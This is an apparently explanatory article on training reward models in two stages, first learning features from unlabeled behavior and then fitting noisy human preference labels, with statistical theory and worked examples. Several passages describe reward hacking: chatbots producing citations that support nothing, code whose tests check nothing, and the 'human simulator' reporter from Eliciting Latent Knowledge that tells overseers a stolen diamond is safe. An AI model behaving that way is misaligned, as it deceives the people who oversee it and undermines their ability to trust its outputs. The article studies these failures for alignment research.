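# Learning Reward-Model Features Before Adding Noisy Human Preference Labels

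## Reward models, noisy preference labels and what separating them means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores behavior, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement. The score should reflect how good people judge the behavior to be. Developers use reward models when they cannot write a formula for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviors, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a second model, which produces the answers or movements, to earn high scores. Errors in the comparisons can distort the scores and so affect what the second model learns. The second model may also learn behavior that earns a high score without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

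People make mistakes when they compare behaviors, and one proposed protection is to train the reward model in two stages. The model first learns features from behavior that nobody has judged. Features are the internal quantities it computes from a behavior before it produces a score. Only afterwards does the model learn from the comparisons. The method is appealing because features learned without the comparisons cannot have absorbed their errors. But those features may lack something that people care about, and the comparisons may then come too late to add it. The outcome depends largely on the kind of errors in the comparisons and on how far the comparisons can still change the features.

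### From comparisons to a score

To collect a comparison, a developer shows an annotator a prompt and two responses and asks which is better, often on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually reduce the answer to a single bit before training. This bit, the preference label, records which response was chosen and which was rejected. The label is a relative judgment, so the chosen response may be wrong if the other was worse.

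The standard way to turn such labels into scores goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r and sets the chance that an annotator prefers a to b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which, as Lambert derives, amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

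loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Nothing in this loss distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones, and its gradient (the size of the push that training gives) is largest where a label contradicts the current scores. Suppose the model already scores the better response 2 points higher than the worse one. A wrong label then narrows that lead with a gradient of 0.88, about seven times the gradient of 0.12 with which a correct label widens it.

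An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) illustrates how a preference label can be wrong. A participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". One traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The other said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant chose the answer about Venus. The next page presented the other answer as the participant's choice and asked for a reason, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. If a developer had recorded that second verdict, training would have raised the score of the false answer and lowered the score of the better one.

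The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes something about how people choose, and that assumption may not hold. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that using a poor model of human choices risks a poor approximation of the reward behind them.

### Features and the reward head

Most reward models compute the score in two parts, which one can write as

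r(x) = w·φ(x).

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers, the features of behavior x, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and the weights form the reward head. According to Lambert, the usual design for language adds a small linear layer to a pretrained language model, which turns the model's internal state at the last word-piece of the response into a single score. In Llama-type models this state has 4,096 numbers, so the head has about 4,096 weights, while the network that computes the features has billions.

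Putting the split into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ(w·(φ(a) − φ(b))).

If the features stay fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression, and the labels only reweight those features. Training adjusts just a few thousand numbers, which leaves less room to memorize individual labeling mistakes. But if two behaviors have identical features, the difference is zero and no choice of w can separate them, no matter how many labels there are or how accurate they are. For example, a head on features that record length and tone but nothing related to factual accuracy could not learn to prefer the answer about Venus for being true.

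*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* makes the split easy to see because it uses few features. The study predicts which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer when only one draws on stored facts about them. In one run, it described each pair by 12 features, including the relevance of the memories and unwarranted personal assumptions, and fitted only the 12 weights and a constant to the users' choices. The fitted model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, against 59.6% for a language model that judged the pairs directly. But the features depended on the labels, because a language model had proposed them after reading comparisons together with the users' verdicts. A small head on fixed features is therefore not enough for two-stage training in the sense that matters here, which also requires the features to come from behavior without judgments.

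Some developers instead prompt a language model to write a verdict on a pair of responses. These generative reward models have no separate head, and the split applies to them only loosely.

### Random flips, feature-dependent noise and systematic error

The simplest kind of label error is the random flip, in which every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses this definition. If a fraction p of the correct labels for a pair would favor a over b, then a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)p of the noisy labels does. For example, if ε is 20% and every correct label favors a, 80% of the noisy labels do. The noisy majority matches the correct majority as long as ε is below one half, and at one half the labels contain no information.

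Human labeling mistakes are probably more common on some pairs than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces the constant ε with a function N(a, b) that depends on properties of the two behaviors. A label may be wrong because two robot walks look nearly the same, or because the deciding detail, a soccer ball in the paper's example, is barely visible. In one version, the probability of a flip is the inverse of the squared distance between the two trajectories, capped at 1. Another version flips the labels of the pairs whose scores from the current reward model are closest. In these experiments, a scripted teacher computes the correct labels from a known reward and the researchers then corrupt them, so they know the noise function exactly, whereas with human annotators they would have to guess it.

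The Bradley-Terry model already includes a mild form of feature-dependent noise. Im and Li also study labels drawn with probability σ((r*(a) − r*(b))/ω), where r* is the true reward and ω sets the level of uncertainty. Under this formula, labels are almost random for near ties and rarely wrong for clear cases. Setting ω = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula, and a larger ω only shrinks all reward differences by the same factor. The standard loss therefore already accounts for annotators who waver on close pairs, and errors that don't follow this pattern are more worrying.

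Systematic error is a consistent bias toward something other than what the labels should measure. Lambert lists biases toward a response's opening words, agreement with the user, length and formatting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* adds that people can prefer a fluent wrong answer because it sounds confident. A bias toward length can be modeled as an extra term in the formula, σ(r*(a) − r*(b) + β·(length(a) − length(b))). If b is better by 1 but a is long enough for the extra term to reach 2, then 73% of annotators will choose the worse response.

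Systematic error and feature-dependent noise both depend on features, but systematic error consistently favors responses with some property. Li, Kethireddy and Das assume that N(a, b) equals N(b, a), so a pair is equally hard in either order and the errors favor neither longer responses nor any other property. If each annotator errs independently and less than half the time on every pair, asking more people and taking the majority recovers the right label. But the majority of a thousand annotators could still be wrong if they share a bias toward longer responses.

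Honest disagreement, by contrast, is not an error. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. That question has no right answer. The same can be true of more serious subjects. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 chatbot prompts was. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline, and the researchers treat the spread of ratings as information about people's values. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings on average, and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation on their own and about 7% in combination, compared with 27% for properties of the prompts. Still, fitting safety models to individual raters improved the predictions, which would not happen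 if the raters differed only through random slips.

Annotators can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own reading with perfect consistency.

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent two sincere but opposed preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss fits a compromise between them, just as it would if one side's labels were mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* notes that the standard method treats every label as a noisy sample of one stable preference, and that datasets often do not record reliably which annotator gave which label. Without that record, researchers usually cannot tell mistakes from sincere disagreement afterwards.

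### How often annotators agree, with others and with themselves

Much of the research on label noise uses HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2022)*. According to Wu, the dataset's own figure for agreement between researchers and annotators is 63%, while chance would give 50%. Im and Li cite later work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%.

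These two numbers are more consistent than they may seem. If two people err independently at rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 63% agreement corresponds to an ε of about 25%. If the researchers never erred, the annotators' error rate would be 37%. Both calculations treat every disagreement as somebody's error, so they overstate the error rates to the extent that people's preferences really differed.

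Asking the same person twice removes that ambiguity. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged pairs they had already seen, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with errors being more common on close pairs. The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments.

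Ghafouri and colleagues look for the same instability in two existing datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, which collects people's scores for chatbot responses, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. PRISM has 683 pairs of near-duplicates in which the same person rated both items, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. The researchers examined 44 such gaps among exact repeats and, based on the content, classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning ratings with no opinion behind them. The annotators did not report this themselves. The corresponding rate in PluriHarms was 36%, but some of those pairs differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. Where two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart.

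Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts, but their counts give about 11%. They used PluriHarms, where people rate single prompts rather than make comparisons. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters for each prompt and calls the prompt harmful if most of them rate it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 prompts relative to drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 17 flips are about 11%. Only adding the two counts gives a figure near 18.6%.

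Even at 11%, the finding is of interest because the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If that difference holds up, instability in these data is partly systematic error, which averaging will not remove. Some of the gap could also arise because people who rate most prompts near the top of the scale have little room to vary between ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

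Wu's experiment tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, and four times each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, without telling them. They did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that asking annotators to justify a label is a weak check on it. It does not give an error rate for labels, because the original choices may still have been sound. Participants saw both responses when they made their choices but only one when they explained them. The same participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time.

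### Unlabeled behavior, and how far the labels may change the features

Unlabeled behavior is any behavior that comes without a human judgment of its quality. For language, the largest source is web text. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to imitate web text as "an agglomeration of behaviors". Web text counts as unlabeled because nobody graded each passage for training, but it is full of reviews, corrections and complaints, so features learned from it may already reflect much of what people approve of. Chatbot responses that no annotator has compared are closer to a reward model's task, and a chatbot can produce them in any quantity. For robots and games, unlabeled behavior consists of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

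A model usually learns features from such material by self-supervised learning, which takes its targets from the data: the next word of a text, or the next state of a robot. Two-stage training then fits the preference labels on top. How strictly it keeps the stages apart is a matter of degree. Write φ₀ for the features at the end of the unlabeled stage. The second stage can minimize

preference loss(w, φ) + λ · distance(φ, φ₀),

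where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. An unlimited penalty amounts to freezing: the features stay at φ₀ and the labels train only the reward head. With no penalty the labels may change every weight in the network, which is full fine-tuning. Anchoring covers the ground between, where labels can change the features but pay for each departure from the pretrained ones. A small λ lets a strong and repeated signal in the labels build a missing feature, and it also lets in errors that are equally strong and repeated.

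The length of training also matters. Lambert reports that developers most often make only one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. A short run leaves the weights fairly close to their starting values, so full fine-tuning in practice may already include some anchoring, even without a penalty in the loss. Im and Li's theory also covers a limited number of training steps, and it allows the feature network to be either fixed or trainable.

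Language reward models routinely start from a pretrained language model. Adding a head and training on preference comparisons is therefore already two-stage training, and researchers rarely compare it with learning features from the labels alone. The practical questions for language are how much the labels should be allowed to change the pretrained features, and whether a further unlabeled stage, on responses like those the reward model will score, adds anything to what the model learned from web text. Robot reward models are small enough to train from random weights, so researchers can directly compare training with and without pretrained features, though not every robot study does. In their experiments on feature-dependent noise, Li and colleagues used unsupervised pre-training for the reward model in every environment. Their results therefore show how different kinds of noise compare,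 but not whether pre-training helped against them.

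## Statistical theory: what fixed features filter out and what they leave out

Two-stage training is easiest to analyze when the features are frozen, because the labels then set only the weights of the reward head. The resulting reward model can have two kinds of error. Estimation error is inaccuracy in the weights caused by having few or noisy labels. Approximation error is what remains even with the best weights, because the features don't capture part of the true reward. A smaller set of features reduces estimation error but is more likely to leave out something people care about.

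### How flips and missing features affect the weights

Let x = φ(a) − φ(b) be the difference between the features of two behaviors. Suppose the d numbers in x are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The true difference in reward is u·x, where u is the list of true weights, scaled to length 1. A correct label y is +1 when u·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. Unlike labels in the Bradley-Terry model, correct labels here are not random, even when the two rewards are close. Noise then flips each label with probability ε.

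A simple estimate of the weights is the average of label times difference over the n labels:

ŵ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢxᵢ.

If annotators tend to choose the response with more of some feature, that feature gets a positive weight. The expected value of this estimate is

(1 − 2ε) · √(2/π) · u, where √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels cancels an equal fraction of correct ones, which leaves 1 − 2ε of the signal. The flips therefore shrink the expected weight vector without changing its direction, and only the direction affects which behavior ranks higher.

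The labels also add random error in every direction other than u. After averaging, this error has a total length of about √(d/n), with or without flips. The angle between the estimated and the true weights then follows from

tan(angle) ≈ √(d/n) / (0.80 · (1 − 2ε)).

*Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) shows that this crude method has a squared error, relative to the signal, of order d/n. No method can improve on that order without further assumptions about u.

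A Gaussian x is equally likely to point in any direction, and the two sets of weights disagree on a fraction angle/180° of all directions, so accuracy on clean pairs (those with correct labels) is 1 − angle/180°. In *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, Plan and Vershynin (2012) study the same problem in signal processing, where each measurement of an unknown signal returns only a plus or a minus. They prove that the direction can be recovered even if the flip rate ε is close to one half, but the number of measurements needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At 25% flips that is four times as many as without flips, and at 40% it is 25 times as many.

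Suppose the features lack part of the reward. Let c be the correlation between the true reward and the best score that the kept features allow, and let the missing part be independent of those features. The missing part influences the labels, but a head on the kept features cannot predict it, so it acts as noise. Plan and Vershynin's formula covers this case, in which noise is added before the measurement is reduced to a plus or a minus. The signal shrinks by a further factor of c, which makes the angle somewhat larger, and the learned score has a correlation of c · cos(angle) with the true reward. More labels bring the angle toward zero, but the correlation cannot exceed c.

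### A worked example with 20 and 2,000 features

Suppose a developer has 2,000 labels, of which 25% are randomly flipped, and can choose between three sets of features. The first has 20 features that contain the whole reward. The second also has 20 features, but their best score has a correlation of only 0.8 with the true reward. The third has 2,000 features, which contain the whole reward along with much that is irrelevant. The formulas above give these accuracies on clean pairs:

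| Features | 2,000 labels, no flips | 2,000 labels, 25% flips | 100,000 labels, 25% flips | Limit with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, containing the whole reward | 96.0% | 92.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 20, correlation 0.8 with the reward | 79.0% | 77.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 2,000, containing the whole reward | 71.4% | 62.1% | 89.2% | 100% |

Flipped labels reduce performance by more than nine percentage points with the 2,000 features and by less than two with the incomplete set of 20. In this sense, a small set of fixed features filters out random errors. With 2,000 noisy labels, the small set helps even if its features are poor, because 20 features would perform as well as the 2,000 at a correlation of only about 0.43.

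As labels accumulate, the 2,000 features pass the incomplete set's 79.5% ceiling, at about 22,000 labels with random flips and about 5,600 without them. Flips therefore widen the range of dataset sizes in which the incomplete features are the better choice, but they do not raise the ceiling. A developer who expects to collect 100,000 labels would lose almost ten points by keeping the incomplete features frozen.

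The effect of label noise also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Suppose that, instead of flipping labels at random, annotators misjudge each reward difference by an error that is itself standard Gaussian. Their labels are again wrong 25% of the time, but mostly on close pairs. Plan and Vershynin's formula then gives a signal of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random flips, so the same accuracy takes half as many labels. With 2,000 labels, the 2,000 features would reach 66% accuracy instead of 62%. An error rate of about 25%, such as the one estimated for HH-RLHF, is therefore less damaging if the errors fall mainly on close pairs.

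Developers train reward heads with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of a plain average. *Sharp Guarantees for Solving Random Equations with One-Bit Information* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calculates the exact correlation between the learned and true weights for a range of losses, including the logistic loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss on fixed features. It assumes Gaussian data, random label flips, and numbers of labels and features that grow in proportion. The learned weights are again a rescaled copy of the true weights plus random error. For the logistic loss, however, the result requires more than two labels per feature. With fewer, a head can fit every label perfectly, and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. In the example with 2,000 features and 2,000 labels, a head could fit all the labels, including the roughly 500 wrong ones, so developers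 would have to stop training early or penalize large weights.

The example's assumption that all 2,000 features are independent and equally variable makes large feature sets look worse than they would in practice. A language model's features overlap heavily, so their effective number is smaller than their count.

### Bounds for reward learning on known features

Guarantees also exist without the Gaussian assumption. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It proves that the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs that annotators compared, is with high probability at most a constant times √(d/n). It also proves that no method can improve on this rate in general.

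The constant can be large because it grows roughly as e^(LB), where L limits the length of the feature vectors and B limits the length of the weights. The relevant factor is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5. This is partly because annotators almost always agree when one response is far better, so their labels give little information about the size of the gap.

A reward model can have a small error on the compared pairs and still be unsafe to optimize, and freezing good features does not by itself prevent this form of reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many labels there are. The loss comes from responses that the comparisons rarely cover, since the features are complete and the labels follow the assumed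 model exactly. If each response is instead scored by the low end of its plausible range of rewards, which penalizes poorly covered responses, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add random flips to this kind of analysis. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model, and assume fixed features. Their bound is of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), so flips enter just as they do in the example above. They also propose a corrected loss:

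[(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

With 25% of labels flipped, this is 1.5 times the ordinary loss minus half the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on correct labels, and the researchers note that it also works for reward models. It requires the flip rate, which in practice they tune on held-out data. The correction removes bias but cannot restore the information lost to flips, so the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) remains. In the Gaussian example, the flips only shorten the average weights, so correcting their length would not change any ranking.

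How much flips hurt depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. Im and Li model the features of positive and negative examples as two clusters. If the clusters are loose or close together, the number of labels needed grows at least as 1/(1 − 2ε)² and also with the inverse square of each cluster's concentration. Im and Li tested the idea on three Llama models, trained on statements for and against certain behaviors with a growing share of the labels flipped. For one behavior, a wish to remove safety precautions, the distance between the two groups' average features was 3.3 in a 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in its instruction-tuned version. Models with larger distances were more robust to flips. This supports the view that better features protect against noise, but not specifically that unlabeled data supply them, because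 instruction tuning relies on examples and judgments that developers selected.

A developer can also keep many features and assume that only a few matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) assume in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that only k of the d true weights are nonzero, without knowing which. The best achievable squared error then falls from order d/n to order k · log(d/k)/n. For 20 relevant features among 2,000, k · log(d/k) is about 92. With 2,000 labels and 25% flips, the formula from the worked example would give about 84% accuracy for 92 features, compared with 62% for all 2,000 features. This is only a rough guide, because the bound holds up to a constant.

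Finding the best set of k features is too slow in general, so Yao and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which makes most weights exactly zero. Under conditions on how strongly the features overlap, this comes close to the best rate. On a frozen Llama model with 2,048 features, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% on two public preference datasets. The head used about 4% of the features with 800 labels and about 7% with 3,200. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the same penalty on the head improved accuracy by only 0.9%. The experiments added no controlled noise to the labels, which contained whatever errors the datasets already had, so they do not show how well the penalty works at a known noise level.

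### Biased annotators and correlated features

Systematic error behaves differently from random flips because it turns the weights. Suppose that quality and length are independent, and that annotators prefer the response with the higher value of

quality + 0.5 · length.

If length is one of the features, the head learns exactly this combination, which is 26.6° away from quality alone. That angle caps accuracy at about 85%. If the features omit length, its influence on the labels acts as noise, and the weights converge to quality alone. This weakens the signal slightly, which takes 25% more labels to offset. With 20 features, 2,000 labels and 25% random flips on top of the bias, accuracy is about 83% if the features include length and 91% if they omit it.

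This is the strongest theoretical case for fixed features, since no number of additional labels from the same annotators would achieve as much. But frozen features filter out anything they don't represent, whether it is a bias in the labels or part of what people value. This limited the incomplete features to 79.5%.

Both results assume that the omitted quantity is independent of the features that remain. If it is not, the kept features partly stand in for it. Suppose that the features omit length but include the number of bullet points, which is unrelated to quality and has a correlation of 0.8 with length. One can then split length into a part that bullet points predict and a remainder:

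length = 0.8 · bullet points + remainder.

The annotators' criterion becomes quality + 0.4 · bullet points + noise. Logistic regression on the kept features gives bullet points 0.4 times the weight of quality, and accuracy cannot exceed about 88%. Removing length improves accuracy by only three points.

The same substitution helps when the omitted quantity is something people value. In the earlier example, 20 features had a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. If the developer adds one feature with a correlation of 0.8 with the missing part, the ceiling rises from 79.5% to about 88%. This gain lasts only while that correlation holds. Suppose the missing part is factual accuracy and the added feature counts citations. A chatbot trained on this reward could learn to produce citations that support nothing, and the reward model would still score them highly.

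The plain average is less reliable here because each feature's weight also reflects the effects of other features correlated with it. Logistic regression separates these effects, but only among the features included in the regression.

### What unlabeled behavior cannot reveal

The worked example did not explain how a developer would find the right 20 features. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, analyze two-stage training in general, with m unlabeled examples for the features and n labeled ones for the head. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound its error by

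√(complexity of the features / m) + √(complexity of the head / n).

Training on labels alone gives √(complexity of both together / n). If unlabeled data are plentiful, the first term nearly vanishes and the labels are needed only to determine the head, which is the intended benefit of two-stage training.

The result assumes that the label depends on the behavior only through the features, which corresponds to c = 1 and rules out approximation error. It also assumes that the unlabeled data contain information about the features. Ge and colleagues show that this second assumption can fail completely. If the data are Gaussian and equally variable in every direction, and the features are unknown weighted sums of the data, then all choices of weights are equally compatible with the data, so no number of unlabeled examples helps identify the features.

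The 2,000 features of the worked example are data of this kind, so unlabeled pairs could not show which 20 matter. Real behavior has more structure, because some properties vary more than others and some help predict the next word or a robot's next state. Self-supervised learning keeps such properties, and two-stage training works to the extent that people's judgments depend on them. Behavior data without judgments cannot show whether they do.

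Even if features learned from unlabeled data contain the right information, they may not separate it into meaningful parts. A representation is disentangled when each feature tracks a single underlying factor, such as an object's color or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabeled data without assumptions about both the data and the method. For any set of two or more independent factors, the proof constructs infinitely many alternative sets that have the same distribution and can produce exactly the same observations, but in which every factor depends on all the original ones.

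If factual accuracy and length are independent standard Gaussians, then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are too. An algorithm given only unlabeled responses therefore cannot determine whether the underlying factors are accuracy and length or these two mixtures.

This particular mixing does not harm an ordinary reward head, because any weighted sum of accuracy and length is also a weighted sum of the mixtures. But it defeats two of the protections described above. A developer can remove a length bias by dropping a feature only if one feature represents length alone, and dropping either mixture would discard half of the information about accuracy. The sparsity penalty also fails, because if an algorithm mixes 2,000 features in this way, a reward that depended on 20 of them will usually depend a little on all 2,000 mixtures.

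Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because real data have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They therefore trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled features reduced the number of labels needed for later tasks. The datasets contained simple images, such as shapes, toys and cars, and the experiments did not involve preferences or label noise.

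Unlabeled data also do not determine whether a reward should increase or decrease with a feature. Suppose an algorithm finds a feature that measures politeness perfectly. A reward that increases with politeness and one that decreases with it are equally compatible with the unlabeled responses. Any criterion that ranks behaviors can likewise be reversed, and choosing between the two rankings requires a further assumption or a judgment. With 20 features, each of which could raise or lower the reward, there are more than a million possible combinations.

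A few noisy labels can be enough to determine whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, which unlabeled behavior cannot determine in any amount. If the reward depends on a single feature and 25% of labels are randomly flipped, the majority of 11 labels gives the right sign about 97% of the time. This requires that the feature exists and that the errors do not consistently favor the wrong side.

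Expert demonstrations are an exception because the experts were chosen for behaving well. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) learn first from demonstrations without rewards and then from preference labels. They assume that the expert behaves optimally, and use the demonstrations to restrict the later search to policies (rules for choosing actions) that resemble the expert's. For a fixed number of preference queries, the loss relative to the best policy falls toward zero as the number of demonstrations grows. In theory, then, learning from behavior before preferences helps, but here the behavior has already been judged good. The analysis also assumes that the features that determine preferences are known, so it does not show that they can be learned from demonstrations.

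## Whether noisy labels pick out what people value or what annotators will say

If a model has already used unlabeled behavior to learn a feature for what people value, preference labels only have to identify that feature, and even poor labels might be enough. But a model that learns from human writing probably also learns to predict what people will say about a piece of work, including their mistakes. Preference labels record what annotators say, so a feature that accurately predicts their verdicts fits the labels at least as well as the feature for what people value. AI alignment researchers have debated which feature training would select, mostly through argument and small constructed examples.

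### The argument that labels only need to point

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) estimates about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning, without any special effort, would produce an AI system that pursues human values.

The argument assumes that any model that predicts the human world well must contain information about human values, because values affect what people do. Having that information is of little use if nobody can find it. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would also contain that person's values, but nobody could locate them. Wentworth therefore thinks the hard part is pointing to values inside the model, not learning them.

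Wentworth's next premise is that realistic models store high-level concepts in a form that is easy to find. Some image networks have a single neuron, or a single direction in their internal state, that responds to trees, although nobody trained them to label trees. He explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that still matters far away from it. The position of each cell in a trunk has no predictable effect at a distance, so a model with limited capacity does better to keep the summary and discard the cell positions. Different models should then arrive at similar concepts.

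The argument also depends on human values being a concept of this kind. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive models will represent them simply. In the comments, however, he is fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. Even if he is right only about the things people care about, that would still help a reward model, because once it had features for those things, the labels would be needed only to set the weights.

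The last step relies on labels, which are always an imperfect proxy for values. Wentworth argues that if the labels are noisy enough, they will be consistent with both people's real values and the process that actually produced them. A model that already has a simple feature for values can then score well by using it, and training may never provide enough evidence to replace it with a model of the labeling process. The labels must be good enough for the model to pick out values, but too poor for it to learn how annotators go wrong. Wentworth says labels that meet both conditions may not exist, and gives the step a 10–20% chance of working even if the model has the right feature.

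### An example: code that looks tested

Suppose annotators compare programs by reading them, without running them. They prefer programs that come with tests, because tested code usually works, but some of the tests check nothing. The model has learned one feature for whether a program works and another for whether it looks tested to a reader, both from unlabeled code and discussions of code.

| First program | Second program | "Works" favors | "Looks tested" favors |
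|---|---|---|---|
| Works, real tests | Fails, no tests | First | First |
| Works, no tests | Fails, empty tests | First | Second |
| Works, empty tests | Works, no tests | Neither | First |
| Works, real tests | Fails, empty tests | First | Neither |

Labels on pairs like those in the first row support both features equally. Pairs like those in the second row separate the two features most sharply, but the annotators' labels on them support the wrong feature.

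Even heavy random noise does not hide this once there are enough labels. Suppose that 2% of 2,000 pairs separate the two features, and that 25% of labels are randomly flipped. Of those 40 pairs, about 30 will be labeled in favor of the program that looks tested and 10 in favor of the program that works. Each label for the first program multiplies the odds in favor of "looks tested" by 3, and each label for the second divides them by 3. Together, the 40 labels favor "looks tested" by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one.

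Wentworth's window does exist with fewer labels if the unlabeled stage gives "works" a head start. Suppose training initially favors "works" by 100 to 1. Cancelling that lead takes about eight separating pairs, or about 420 labels in all. There must also be enough labels to distinguish "works" from irrelevant features. With 100 labels, "works" would match about 74, while the best of 1,000 irrelevant features would match about 66 by luck. The window therefore runs from roughly 100 to 420 labels.

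With 40% flips, the window runs from roughly 700 to 2,800 labels. Both ends move by nearly the same factor, so in this simple model noise shifts the window but barely changes the ratio between its ends. The size of the head start and how rarely the two features disagree matter more. If the features disagreed on 10% of pairs, about 84 labels would cancel the head start, and the window would close.

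A real reward head can give weight to both "works" and "looks tested", so the change would be gradual. Freezing the features would not prevent it. A model pretrained on human text may well represent what impresses human readers, and "looks tested" would then be among the frozen features.

### The human simulator

Chris Leong raised a version of this objection in a comment on Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*. He pointed out that a good predictive model would also have concepts for what various groups of people say about values. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will probably fit them better than values themselves do. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail most of the time, even if natural abstractions exist.

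"Looks tested" is a crude version of such a concept, and more careful annotators could rule it out. If they ran some of the programs, they would sometimes prefer working code to code with empty tests. But a feature that predicts the annotators' verdicts would fit the new labels too. The truth can never fit a group's labels better than a perfect prediction of what that group will say, and it fits them equally well only if the annotators make no mistakes.

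Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system learns to predict what a camera will show after a series of actions, which requires no human judgment. A second part, the reporter, then learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, with people's answers as training data. The reporter can use everything the first part has computed. This is two-stage training, with the reporter in place of the reward head.

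The intended reporter, called the direct translator, reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that nobody can tell, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. On questions that people answer correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same loss. When a label is mistaken, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

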